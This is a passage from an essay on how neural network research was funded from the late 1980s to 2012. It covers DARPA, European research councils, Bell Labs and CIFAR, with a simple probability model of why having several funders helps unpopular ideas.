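The study ran from October 1987 to February 1988. Its panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Marvin Minsky, co-author of *Perceptrons*. The physicist Richard Feynman asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques did the same job. The study's director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, had built some of the first learning networks around 1959, and many panelists were prominent supporters of the field. Even so, Widrow complained of hype and extravagant claims, and wrote that the field still had to show it could solve important problems better than anything else. He described government funding at the time as at "low levels".

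The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988, DARPA announced only $33 million over 17 months, after which it would review the results and decide whether to continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). That is about $23 million a year, a little under half the rate the study proposed.

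DARPA also asked for the comparison that Feynman wanted. According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, part of the money would go to comparing the speed, accuracy and cost of neural networks with those of Bayesian classifiers, which sort examples by estimated probability. The first applications were to sonar signals, continuous speech and military target recognition.

The results were good enough for DARPA to extend the program to eight years. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, report that neural networks showed "clear superiority" on speech, sonar and targets, though they give no figures. Joshua Alspector sat on one of the study's panels, so he is not a neutral judge. The program also paid for specialized neural network chips, but ordinary digital chips improved steadily and soon made them obsolete.

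The eight years from 1988 ended in 1996, about when machine learning researchers began to turn against neural networks. DARPA's next program devoted to them, on deep learning, began in 2009. Alspector and Dietterich call the interval "a bit of a downturn". DARPA's first program was generous, but it did not fund the field through the years when support was hardest to find. The 2009 program is a better example of backing an unfashionable direction, because it began three years before the ImageNet result.

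### Money in the lean years

Ordinary research grants in Germany and Switzerland paid for some of the most useful work of the 1990s, which was on recurrent networks. These networks feed their own output back in at the next step, so they suit speech and text, but they were very hard to train. Backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through every time step, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, after 100 steps the signal shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from events that far back.

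Sepp Hochreiter analyzed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. In 1997 he and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a remedy called long short-term memory, whose memory cells pass the signal back with a factor of exactly one. The German Research Foundation, the country's main research council, supported that paper. The Swiss National Science Foundation then supported further work in Lugano, where Schmidhuber had moved, including a mechanism that lets a cell discard information that is no longer useful. By the mid-2010s technology companies were using long short-term memory for speech recognition and translation.

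Reviewers approved these as ordinary project grants, and neither council had a special program for unpopular ideas. The grants are therefore an exception to the claim that reviewers everywhere shut out neural networks.

In Britain, David Sainsbury of the supermarket family set up the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which funded the unit at University College London that Hinton left Toronto to direct in 1998. The unit studied theoretical neuroscience as well as machine learning, so once again support for neural networks did not depend on persuading computer scientists of their value.

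Hinton spent only three years at the Gatsby unit, but CIFAR was apparently not supporting neural networks at all during that time. He first circulated contrastive divergence, the training method behind his 2006 work on deep networks, as a Gatsby technical report in 2000. The best-known early result of CIFAR's program therefore came partly from research that a British charity had paid for.

Canada's research council, NSERC, provided less generous but more dependable funding. Its Discovery Grants usually run for five years and support a researcher's general program of work instead of a single project. This is people-based funding, so recipients can change topics or methods halfway through without applying again. A professor who believed in neural networks still had to convince a committee, but mainly that she was a productive scientist with a sensible program. NSERC typically gives a grant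 to more than half of those who apply, so a Canadian researcher with an odd idea could usually count on enough money for a student or two.

### The off-road robots

DARPA returned to neural networks through robotics in 2003, six years before its deep learning program. It gave a contract to Net-Scale Technologies, a small New Jersey company that worked with LeCun, by then at New York University (NYU). The contract appears on the cover of Net-Scale's *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004). The team put two cameras on a radio-controlled toy truck, drove it around obstacles by hand, and recorded the video along with the driver's steering.

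They then trained a convolutional network to predict the steering angle directly from the two camera images. According to NYU, the network had 71,900 adjustable weights and took roughly four days to train on about 95,000 video frames using an ordinary processor. Afterwards the truck could steer itself through a cluttered backyard.

Larry Jackel, a DARPA program manager who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, made more use of this result than any other official. In a 2004 talk, *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, he described the problems with DARPA's existing robots. They measured distances with lasers or paired cameras, could not see obstacles more than about 100 feet away, and got stuck in dead ends. Engineers had to write special software for each kind of obstacle. Jackel's dog Ben didn't have these problems, even though his eyes were two inches apart and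 he had no laser. Jackel then showed a video of the truck and announced a new program on learned navigation.

That program, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), started in December 2004, a few months after CIFAR's program. According to NYU, the truck contributed to DARPA's decision to launch LAGR. LeCun and Net-Scale led one of ten teams (eight, by another NYU count), and every team received the same robot. NYU's *The purpose of the LAGR project* describes how DARPA's staff loaded each team's software onto their own robot and ran it three times over ground the team had never seen. The software could use what it learned on the first run to do better on the next two.

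DARPA paid for LeCun's work on neural networks in the mid-2000s, when they were near their least popular. Hadsell (2008), a doctoral thesis written under LeCun, acknowledges that DARPA's LAGR program inspired and funded much of the research. DARPA wanted robots that could learn, but it didn't require teams to use neural networks. LeCun told Scientific American that nobody knew how to program a robot for every natural obstacle, which is why DARPA was willing to pay for research on learning and vision.

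LeCun had other sponsors too. According to NYU's list of his group's projects, the NSF sponsored work on object recognition from 2003, and the ONR and NSF sponsored a later project that used deep learning. DARPA, the ONR and the NSF sponsored a project on unsupervised deep learning that began in September 2004. CIFAR is not listed as a sponsor of any of these projects, although LeCun was a member of its program.

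### Why it helps to have several funders

Funder plurality means that several independent bodies pay for research and any one of them can say yes. Suppose that each of n funders accepts a proposal with probability q, and that their decisions are independent. Each rejects it with probability 1 − q, so all of them reject it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore

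P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance that any one funder accepts | One funder | Five funders | Ten funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Unpopular ideas gain the most from having more funders. With one funder, a popular idea in the bottom row is ten times as likely to get money as an unpopular idea in the top row. With five funders it is about four times as likely, and with ten, two and a half times.

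This depends heavily on the funders' being independent. Suppose that with probability r they all consult the same reviewers and reach the same verdict, and that otherwise they decide separately. The chance of at least one acceptance becomes

P = rq + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

For five funders and q = 10 percent, sharing reviewers half the time cuts the chance from 41 percent to about 25 percent, slightly less than three independent funders would provide. If they always share reviewers, it drops to 10 percent, the same as with one funder. Different reviewers can have a similar effect, because specialists who attend the same conferences and admire the same papers will often reject the same proposals.

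The funders of neural networks were probably more independent of one another than a list of research agencies would suggest, because they were asking different questions. A psychologist reviewing a model of reading, a mathematician reviewing a theory of networks and a DARPA manager looking for a better robot had little reason to agree. The System Development Foundation's independence is harder to judge. It had its own money and was unusually willing to fund long shots, but it relied on outside experts, and Stanford's guide does not show how many of them also reviewed for other agencies.

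Funding routes and approaches can vary somewhat within a single agency. Werbos and Steuerwalt gave researchers two routes to NSF funding. In Alspector and Dietterich's article, the computer scientist Daphne Koller recalls that Dave Gunning, a DARPA manager, funded her work on probabilistic methods within a program built mostly on other approaches. When the methods worked, he and his colleagues wrote them into the next program.

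A funder can also approve a small request without being convinced. In 1955 Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation was skeptical of a proposed summer workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. The foundation paid $7,500 for it anyway, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

By the same arithmetic, having many funders also makes bad proposals more likely to be funded. If ten independent funders each have a 5 percent chance of accepting a hopeless proposal, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 40 percent. Having many funders is worthwhile only if an occasional success makes up for many wasted grants. A single grant may also be too small to keep a laboratory going, and researchers who apply to ten funders spend a lot of time writing proposals.

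A funder that deliberately looks for proposals others have rejected can improve an unpopular proposal's chances more than another ordinary funder would. If five funders each independently accept such a proposal 10 percent of the time, its chance of being funded is 41 percent. If the fifth instead accepts 30 percent of the proposals the other four reject, the chance rises to 54 percent. The System Development Foundation came closest to filling this role for neural networks, but it had always planned to spend its money and close. It stopped encouraging new proposals in 1984 and shut down in June 1988, several years before neural networks went out of favor again.

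## Industrial laboratories: Bell Labs and the limits of company support

Four months after the System Development Foundation closed, Yann LeCun moved to New Jersey to join Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Bell Labs gave him a large computer, thousands of labeled images, colleagues who designed chips and, eventually, customers. None of the foundations or research councils that backed neural networks offered all of that. But the work depended on AT&T's business plans and ended when those plans changed.

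### How telephone bills paid for research

Until 1984 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Bell Labs, whose inventions included the transistor, had 25,000 employees and a budget of $2 billion in 1982. Most of the staff developed telephone equipment. Research took about 12 percent of the budget, according to *Memories* (Noll, 2015), a history by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s.

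Much of the money for research came from the license contract. *Effects of Deregulation and Divestiture on Research*, part of a 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for the US Congress, describes the arrangement. Each local telephone company paid AT&T up to 2.5 percent of its revenue for technical and administrative services, and AT&T spent about 30 percent of that on research. At most, 75 cents of a $100 telephone bill went to research this way. OTA likens the contract to a tax on calls. AT&T owned the local companies, so they could not withdraw or choose the projects. State regulators occasionally disallowed part of a payment, but otherwise the money came in every year, whether or not the research had produced anything useful.

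Bell Labs researchers didn't have to teach or apply for grants, and they published about 2,000 papers a year. AT&T had little reason to keep their results to itself, because a 1956 antitrust settlement barred it from selling computers and made it license its patents to anyone who paid a reasonable fee.

### What the 1982 agreement changed

In January 1982 AT&T settled another antitrust suit by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. In return, it could sell computers and no longer had to license its patents to anyone who applied. The separation took effect on January 1, 1984, and the license contract ended with it.

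Robert Lucky, a Bell Labs executive at the time, later said that "blue sky thinking" had disappeared along with the license fee. *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* (Law, 2023) quotes him and cites a press estimate that AT&T's assets fell from about $152 billion to $34 billion. AT&T was richer than those figures suggest. OTA expected its annual revenue to fall only from $69 billion to $57 billion, largely because it kept its profitable long-distance business.

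AT&T could still afford research, but the money was no longer guaranteed. The company now charged the cost to its remaining businesses, about half to long distance and half to equipment and computers. Those businesses faced competition, and management could change the research budget each year.

The early evidence shows little damage from the breakup. In a study for the National Science Foundation, Noll compared staffing, budgets and patents before and after it and found that research and development had held up well, though he was uneasy about the future. Weingarten and Wilk, in *Research and Development Policy in the United States*, reached much the same conclusion from OTA's work. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* reports that the companies that succeeded the Bell System took out fewer patents but produced no fewer top inventions. US patenting in the affected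 fields grew 19 percent more than in comparable ones, or about 1,000 extra patents a year according to ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), and companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the growth.

Lucky could still be right, because budgets and patent counts don't measure whether researchers felt free to pursue ideas with no expected product. But AT&T founded its neural network department in 1984, the year the license contract ended, so the guaranteed income from the monopoly did not pay for LeCun's work, at least not directly. That income had paid to build the laboratory, hire many of its scientists and establish the habit of leaving them alone, all of which outlasted it. OTA had also predicted that computer science would be one of the safer fields at Bell Labs, since AT&T could now sell the results.

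### Reading postal digits

Richard Howard and Larry Jackel, who founded the Adaptive Systems Research Department, both came from research on microelectronics and devices. (Jackel later ran DARPA's off-road robot program.) They originally aimed to build neural networks directly in silicon. They soon needed a problem to test the networks on, and the US Postal Service supplied images of handwritten ZIP codes from real envelopes.

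In 1988 John Denker and eight colleagues in the department reported a network that misread 6 percent of the digits. LeCun arrived that October with software for a convolutional network, which he had written as a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto. He told Mitchell that within two months the network had beaten every earlier result on the postal data.

| System | Digits misread |
|---|---|
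| Denker and colleagues, 1988 | 6% |
| LeCun's first postal network, 1989 | 5% |
| LeCun's improved network, 1990 | 3.4% |
| People, by the department's estimate | 2.5% |

In two years the department closed about three-quarters of the gap between its first network's performance and that of people. This estimate is rough because the set of images changed between 1988 and 1990 and the figure for people comes from a private communication between researchers. Still, the department made steady progress on a task that somebody outside the field cared about.

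The digits were also tidier than the ones on envelopes. Postal Service contractors at the State University of New York had cut the ZIP codes into single digits, and LeCun's team removed stray marks and scaled every digit to the same size. The team called this "minimal preprocessing" in the 1989 paper, although some of them later acknowledged that separating the digits was very difficult. Law argues that the department's talk of brains and perception hid how much human work went into the results. A Bell Labs system that the Postal Service tried in the early 1990s read about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and passed the rest to human sorters.

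The department also designed its own chips because ordinary processors ran the networks slowly. In 1990, Hans Peter Graf and colleagues built one for recognizing patterns, and others followed in 1991. One of these, ANNA, could read a thousand characters a second, which the department said was 50 to 500 times the speed of conventional hardware. AT&T was the country's twelfth-largest maker of integrated circuits in the mid-1980s, so a small research group there could get expert help with chips.

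LeCun, Denker and their colleague Sara Solla also found that they could improve a trained network by deleting weights it didn't need, a technique they named "optimal brain damage".

### The check reader

Development groups elsewhere in AT&T asked to use the results. The first applications were internal. One system helped employees search the company's technical papers, another processed orders for new telephone service, and a third turned scanned tables into text.

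Checks were harder to read than single digits because people run their figures together, so the program could not be told in advance where one digit stops and the next begins. LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner therefore had it try many ways of cutting up the handwriting. The network scores each candidate piece, and the program arranges the pieces in a graph where each path from left to right is one possible reading of the amount. It then searches for the best path.

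If the scores are probabilities, the best path has the highest product, or equivalently the lowest sum of −log p. Suppose a stretch of ink could be two digits, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, or a single digit with a probability of 0.6. The sum is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 for the two-digit reading and 0.51 for the one-digit reading, so the program chooses two digits.

The training examples gave the correct amount for each check but did not mark where the digits were. The researchers worked out how to train the whole system together, so that an error in the final amount led to corrections in the network that scored the pieces. LeCun says he was very proud of this work, and AT&T's engineers turned it into a commercial product.

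Banks began using machines that could read thousands of checks an hour. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that on the day in 1995 when he was celebrating the launch, AT&T announced it would split into three companies.

### Three companies, each with a piece

The split separated the people and property the project needed. The engineers who had developed the character readers went to Lucent Technologies, which also took the Bell Labs name. LeCun and other researchers stayed with AT&T, in the new AT&T Labs. NCR, the subsidiary that built the bank machines, became independent and received the two patents on convolutional networks.

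LeCun says nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. He found it depressing that another company owned "a piece of our brain", and he opened champagne when the patents expired in 2007. Under the 1956 settlement AT&T would have had to license such patents to anyone who asked, but the 1982 agreement had removed that duty. The patents may have discouraged LeCun for a while, but by 2004 he was training convolutional networks for DARPA's robots.

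LeCun stopped working on neural networks from 1996 until 2002. MIT Technology Review reports that he was "directed to work on other things". LeCun told Mitchell that he became head of a department, had to decide what it would work on and chose to drop neural networks. The accounts differ on whether the decision was AT&T's or his, but the difference is easy to overstate, because by then AT&T had cut him off from the developers and the product, and the field had lost interest.

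LeCun worked instead with Bottou and others on DjVu, a way of compressing scanned pages so that people could send them over the early internet. AT&T kept paying him to do research while neural networks were out of favor, but on a different subject.

### What spare resources can do

Organizational slack means resources that a firm does not need for its current products, such as money, equipment or staff time. Before 1984, AT&T's regulated income practically guaranteed slack. Afterwards, it depended on how well the business was doing and what managers wanted, as it does for alignment teams inside AI companies today.

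Bell Labs had enough slack to pay for things that would have been hard to get from a project grant: a dataset that seemed huge at the time, custom chips, and engineers who could make a laboratory program work in a bank. The bank was especially useful because it could judge neural networks by how cheaply and accurately they read checks, regardless of fashion or reviewers' opinions. Success with checks didn't show whether networks would also work on photographs, and vision researchers continued to doubt that they would.

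AT&T's slack also supported methods that competed with neural networks. The same group produced the support vector machine, which largely displaced neural networks. Vladimir Vapnik, Corinna Cortes, Isabelle Guyon and Bernhard Boser wrote the early papers on it. Guyon had co-written Denker's 1988 paper on postal digits, and Boser had worked with LeCun on the 1989 network and helped design the chips. Jackel also ran an annual workshop in Snowbird, Utah, which brought in specialists on Bayesian networks, models that represent how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. LeCun names Bayesian networks and support vector machines as the two approaches that pushed neural networks aside.

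This was good for machine learning and reasonable for AT&T, which needed good ways to read handwriting and had no stake in which method won. But anyone who wanted neural networks to survive could not have relied on a laboratory that was just as willing to fund their replacement.

Slack in a company's budget also couldn't guarantee that support would last. In 1982 AT&T's head, Charles Brown, told a Senate committee that basic research was the root of Bell Labs' success and that the company did not intend to skimp on it. He may well have meant it, and the laboratory did continue for years. But his assurance didn't bind later managers or commit the company to any particular project. CIFAR gave its neural computation program far less money, but promised it for five years.

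LeCun copied parts of the Bell Labs arrangement when Facebook hired him in 2013 to start a research laboratory. In Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*, he says he pushed for a separate applied group alongside it because that had worked very well at AT&T. Product teams wanted so much from the applied group that it drifted away from research, and Facebook had to reorganize it. For work with no obvious product, the researchers asked for a few years to themselves first. LeCun also insisted on publishing openly and keeping his post at New York University. He told Mitchell that the laboratory had an amazing twelve-year run but is "changing now", and he has since left the company.

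### NEC and Microsoft

LeCun left AT&T in early 2002 to restart his research on neural networks. He first joined another company laboratory, the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, but left after eighteen months because, as he puts it, the place was not going well. He then moved to a university, which gave him a more secure base.

But NEC did support neural networks while they were still unpopular. Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston worked there on language, where most researchers designed features by hand. They trained a network to give a high score to a real piece of text and a low score to the same text with its central word replaced. To tell the two apart, the network had to learn something about how people use each word, and nobody had to label the examples. LeCun recalls that the title of their work, which described language processing "almost from scratch", upset many specialists. Collobert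 and Weston had published some of these ideas by the late 2000s, several years before the 2012 ImageNet result.

Microsoft's record is similar. Patrice Simard, who led its 2003 work on convolutional networks, had come from Bell Labs. According to Intel, Li Deng of Microsoft worked with Hinton in late 2009 to introduce deep networks to speech recognition. LeCun says IBM became interested at about the same time and pursued the idea more aggressively than Microsoft. Both companies began this work well before most vision researchers were convinced of the value of deep networks. But they already had good reason to want better speech recognition, and Hinton's students in Toronto were getting strong results on a standard test. CIFAR had committed its money five years earlier, with much less evidence to support the decision.

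### Did industry keep the field alive?

Bell Labs' work on neural networks between 1988 and 1996 is industry's strongest claim to having sustained an unfashionable AI direction, although neural networks were popular for much of that time. Researchers there showed that a neural network could do a useful job outside the laboratory, and the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 closely followed their designs. Like DARPA's first program, Bell Labs did its most important work on neural networks before they fell out of favor.

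From 1996 to 2002, when the field most needed support, the best-known industrial project had shut down and its leading researcher was working on document compression. Some of the support in those years came from the Swiss research council and the Gatsby foundation. One laboratory's history can't show that every company had lost interest, and Simard's paper suggests that some work continued or soon resumed. Still, it is hard to argue from this record that industry sustained neural network research through its worst years.

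Bell Labs probably helped the field survive mainly through the people who left. By the end of 2004 Bengio was building a group in Montreal, LeCun was at New York University, Simard was at Microsoft and Jackel was at DARPA.

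## Did patient funding keep neural networks alive?

CIFAR's neural computation program was under way by the end of 2004, and many writers credit it with the later success of neural networks. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, write that neural network research "was kept alive" through a difficult period and that the program "paved the way" for deep learning. People often use this story to argue for patient funding, which runs for years and does not depend on early success.

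The argument is about a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funder. It has four premises:

1. Without CIFAR, neural network research would have shrunk until too few people were left to carry it on.
2. Nobody else would have paid for the work.
3. The people CIFAR funded made the breakthrough of 2012.
4. Without those people, the breakthrough would have come much later or not at all.

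CIFAR could also have made the breakthrough come sooner even if the field was never at risk of disappearing, a more modest claim that is much easier to defend.

### Did the field nearly disappear?

Publication counts show that research on neural networks continued through the 1990s, although Hinton described them on one of his slides as "wiped out again" in that decade. Bianchini and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a large database of journal and conference papers, for 30 terms such as "neural network" and "multilayer perceptron". Researchers in the United States produced about 5,000 matching publications in the 1990s and about 14,000 in the 2000s. Chinese researchers, who had published little on the subject before 2000, produced about 20,000 in the 2000s.

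Neural networks lost ground relative to other methods. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, counted papers matching 64 AI keywords. Neural networks' share of the American papers jumped around 1990 and shrank around 2000, while their share in China held up for longer. But the total number of American papers was growing by about 11 percent a year, which nearly triples it in a decade. Neural networks could therefore have lost almost two-thirds of their share in ten years without the number of neural network papers falling. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), an analysis of machine learning journals and conferences, links the decline in interest to the spread of support vector machines from the mid-1990s.

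Most of the papers in these counts had little to do with the success of deep networks at recognizing photographs in 2012. The search terms also match papers on networks with a single hidden layer, engineering papers that used a network as a ready-made tool, for example in a factory's control system, and even some studies of biological neurons. In the early 2000s, the works that these papers cited most were largely theoretical, such as proofs that a network with enough hidden units can approximate almost any function. Citations of LeCun's 1998 paper and the paper on long short-term memory took off later.

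The survival claim is more plausible for the much smaller group who were trying to do that. Malik, the former skeptic, gives four examples of "true believers" who persisted: Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Schmidhuber. Three of the four belonged to CIFAR's program. The publication counts cannot separate this group from the engineers, so they don't show how close the group came to breaking up.

The neural network research community had nearly broken up once before, so there is some evidence about what happens when it does. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In his account, researchers on the losing side of such a dispute either accept their opponents' view or keep working in isolation and hope to reopen it. A few isolated people and some old papers were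 apparently enough to restart neural network research, but it took about twenty years. CIFAR's supporters therefore have a better case for saying that it prevented a long delay than for saying that it prevented extinction.

CIFAR's history also counts against the claim that its money kept the field going. It apparently funded no neural network research in the six years before 2004. During that time, Hinton made important advances, as did Schmidhuber's group, and LeCun returned to the subject. The program's leading members had already been through several bad years without it.

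### Who paid for the landmark papers?

One way to test whether anyone else would have paid is to look at who funded the most important work. The table covers six landmarks. LeNet is the convolutional network that LeCun and his colleagues described in 1998. "Deep belief nets" refers to the layer-by-layer method that Hinton's group published in 2006, and "greedy layer-wise training" refers to the work in which Bengio's group extended that method to other kinds of network. The training is called greedy because each layer learns in turn without regard to later layers. AlexNet, named after Alex Krizhevsky, is the network that won the ImageNet contest.

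| Work | Known support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | System Development Foundation, Office of Naval Research | Acknowledgments |
| Long short-term memory, 1997 | German Research Foundation | Acknowledgments |
| LeNet, 1998 | AT&T | LeCun's employer |
| Deep belief nets, 2006 | CIFAR, NSERC | Hinton's CIFAR role and his slides |
| Greedy layer-wise training, 2007 | CIFAR | Bengio's membership of the program |
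| AlexNet, 2012 | CIFAR, NSERC | Hinton's CIFAR role and his slides |

The evidence is strongest for the two oldest papers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) thank both of their funders by name in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and the paper on long short-term memory cites a specific German grant. For the other entries, the evidence is where the researchers worked, whether they belonged to CIFAR's program, and Hinton's general statement that NSERC and CIFAR funded the Canadian research. This shows that these organizations supported the researchers, but not that they paid for a particular paper.

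CIFAR was connected to three of the six, all after 2004, and even then it was never the only source of support, because universities paid the members' salaries. AlexNet was essentially a large convolutional network trained with backpropagation, and other organizations had funded both ideas long before CIFAR's program existed. So the claim that nobody else would pay for neural networks is false as stated.

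It may still be true that nobody else would have paid enough. Acknowledgments can't settle that, because they seldom give amounts, often leave out salaries and equipment, and don't show whether the researchers would have done the work anyway. The funders they name may also have had something other than AI in mind, as the Office of Naval Research did.

The larger problem is that an audit of landmark papers includes only finished work. A student who gave up on neural networks in 2003 because no supervisor had money for the work left no paper to check. If CIFAR's main achievement was keeping such students in the field, the audit would miss it.

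It is also harder to identify a likely replacement for CIFAR's meetings than for its research money. The Sloan Foundation's money for San Diego and Jackel's Snowbird workshop had served a similar purpose. But bringing the same people together two or three times a year for a decade is unusual, and an ordinary project grant would not have covered such meetings.

### The people lasted longer than the method

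The best-supported claim in CIFAR's favor is that people in its program made the breakthrough. Hinton led the program, Sutskever had spoken at its summer school, and the winning network followed LeCun's designs.

However, the winning network did not use layer-by-layer pretraining, the program's most celebrated result. Much of the members' effort went into this method after 2006, and Bianchini and colleagues write that it "finally enabled" researchers to train very deep networks. That was a common view at the time, but AlexNet started from random weights and learned from labeled pictures, much as LeCun's networks had in the 1980s. Malik recalls in Communications of the ACM that the work on learning without labels had brought little success on the benchmarks his field cared about.

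Pretraining was not essential outside image recognition either. One of the inventors of long short-term memory points out in an account for Serious Science that the method worked without any unsupervised pretraining. He has an interest in saying so, because his method and Hinton's were rivals for credit, but the dates support him, since long short-term memory was published nine years before deep belief nets.

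The 1986 backpropagation paper already contained much of the answer to the skeptics' main objection. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and that they had seen this happen only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections gives the training program extra directions in which to move, so it can get around the barriers that would otherwise trap it. Researchers reached a similar conclusion twenty-five years later from much larger networks.

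But the 1986 tasks were tiny. In one, a network with two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical, and there are only 64 such rows. In another, a network learned 100 facts about two family trees and then correctly completed four facts it had not seen. A skeptic could accept these results and still doubt that the method would work on a million photographs. Pretraining offered a way around this objection, but the field needed a bigger test of the original method.

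CIFAR's spending on pretraining still did some good. The method gave groups in three cities a reason to keep working on deep networks until better hardware arrived, though they didn't know they were waiting for it. It drew in students such as Salakhutdinov and led to the 2009 result in speech recognition. Researchers also kept citing it. In Bianchini and colleagues' sample, the two main 2006 papers from Hinton's group have about 2,700 and 2,600 citations up to 2018, compared with about 7,200 for AlexNet.

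By 2012 these groups contained people who had spent years getting deep networks to train. Much of what such people know never appears in a paper, for example how to choose the step size or tell a bad idea from a bug. Malik calls training these networks "an art". If CIFAR's money had a lasting effect on image recognition, it was probably through these people and what they taught one another.

### Would somebody else have done it?

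Malik gives much of the credit for AlexNet's success to data and computing power, and CIFAR provided neither. ImageNet was possible only because millions of people had put their photographs on sites such as Flickr. Malik mentions CIFAR only once in his essay, when he says that he and his colleagues thought the CIFAR dataset was a toy.

Patient funding could not have produced the 2012 result in 2005, because the dataset did not exist yet. By 2010, groups everywhere had access to the necessary ingredients. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was outside CIFAR's program, was already training networks on graphics processors. It set the 2010 record on MNIST, and by 2012 its networks recognized traffic signs better than people did.

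The history of backpropagation also suggests that someone else would have discovered it. Rumelhart and colleagues mention that David Parker and LeCun had independently discovered variants, and Werbos had described a version more than a decade earlier. When several people find the same method within a few years, losing any one of them probably delays it only slightly. AlexNet was in some ways an easier step, since it mainly combined published methods with new hardware and data.

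Without the program, the wait for a similar result would have depended on how likely other groups were to try. If those groups together had a one-in-three chance of producing one in any given year, the average wait would have been three years. With a one-in-ten chance, it would have been ten. The first two ImageNet contests had no deep-network entries, so the yearly chance was probably not close to 100%, but it would have risen each year as graphics processors became faster and cheaper.

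A delay of a few years therefore seems more likely than a delay of decades. Neural networks were out of favor for twenty years after the late 1960s, which is a reason for caution about this estimate. But researchers then had no widely known way to train networks with several layers, and no technique of similar importance was missing in 2010.

Events after the contest point the same way. Malik's group had been skeptical of deep networks until 2012, but within about a year of the contest Ross Girshick and colleagues, including Malik himself, had adapted AlexNet to find objects within a picture, and their system beat the best existing ones on a standard test. CIFAR's supporters can take this speed as a sign that its members had got the method into good shape, but the skills were evidently not that hard to acquire once researchers had a reason to learn them. Unlike CIFAR's members, most vision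 researchers before 2012 had lacked the willingness to try deep networks.

### How much credit CIFAR deserves

The best case for CIFAR starts with its members' results. Its program had a few dozen members at most, while thousands of researchers published on neural networks in the 2000s. Yet the breakthroughs in speech, images and translation that Hinton lists all came from members' universities. Members also say the meetings changed what they worked on.

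This record could mean that CIFAR made its members more productive, or that it picked people who would have done well anyway. It certainly picked well, since Hinton and LeCun had done some of their most important work before the program began. Comparing the members with equally able researchers whom CIFAR did not fund would help distinguish the two explanations. Schmidhuber is the obvious candidate, and he did very well without CIFAR's funding, but one person is too few for a reliable comparison.

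The CIFAR program cost so little that advancing a technology this important by even a few months would probably have justified its budget. The low cost is therefore weak evidence for skeptics, though they can also point out that other funders paid for most of the research.

A more serious problem is that most of the testimony comes from people who turned out to be right. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog reviewed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and found that popular histories, which practitioners usually write, give too much space to the author's own past and rely heavily on anecdotes. They warn that such accounts can unintentionally spread false claims. CIFAR's histories have a further problem because the institute raises money partly by telling this story.

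The sentence about CIFAR in Bianchini and colleagues' *Deep Learning in Science* is a small example of how such a claim spreads. Its wording closely follows that of a textbook Bengio helped to write, so anyone who cites both is counting Bengio twice. Bianchini and colleagues look like independent sources because they are economists with no stake in the matter.

In 2004, the main rivals of neural networks were support vector machines and other methods that also learn from examples. Retrospective accounts instead cast the opponent as symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules. Hinton's slides describe a sixty-year battle between neural networks and symbolic AI. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) uses the same division and says that symbolic researchers long mocked and ostracized the other side. That fits the 1970s well, but by 2004 Hinton's group and its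 rivals went to the same conferences and tested their programs on the same digits, so they were less isolated than the battle story implies.

Olazaran quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on scientists' temptation "to write history backward", as if the past had been leading up to the present view. Olazaran goes further, arguing that the winning side's technical superiority results from the way a controversy ends and so cannot explain why it ended. That is hard to accept for the 2012 contest, where every entry was tested on the same images and one made far fewer mistakes. But the warning about hindsight applies to the funding story, where nobody ran a comparable test.

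Testimony from former opponents is more useful, because they have less reason to flatter the winners. *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of the field from a computer vision perspective, credits the neural network researchers who carried on when their papers were sometimes hard to publish. Malik gives them similar credit, but neither source says that a funder made their persistence possible.

Success also determines which funders people write about. People retell the story of this CIFAR program more than any other, but few outside the institute would remember it if the researchers' idea had never worked. The neural network story can therefore show that patient funding sometimes precedes a great success, but not how often. Estimating that would require a list of all the unfashionable directions that funders supported for ten years, including the ones that failed.

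CIFAR's program probably still brought the breakthrough forward, more likely by a few years than by decades. It kept several capable groups in regular contact and helped train students who were ready to try deep networks when the data and processors became available. Other funders had supported those groups until 2004.

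## Choosing a direction that most experts reject

CIFAR funded Hinton's proposal on Mel Silverman's recommendation. If it had asked a panel of computer scientists instead, it would probably have turned the proposal down, even with the same budget. An unfashionable direction's chances of being funded therefore depend partly on how a funder turns opinions into a decision, and most large funders average them.

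### What an average does to a divided panel

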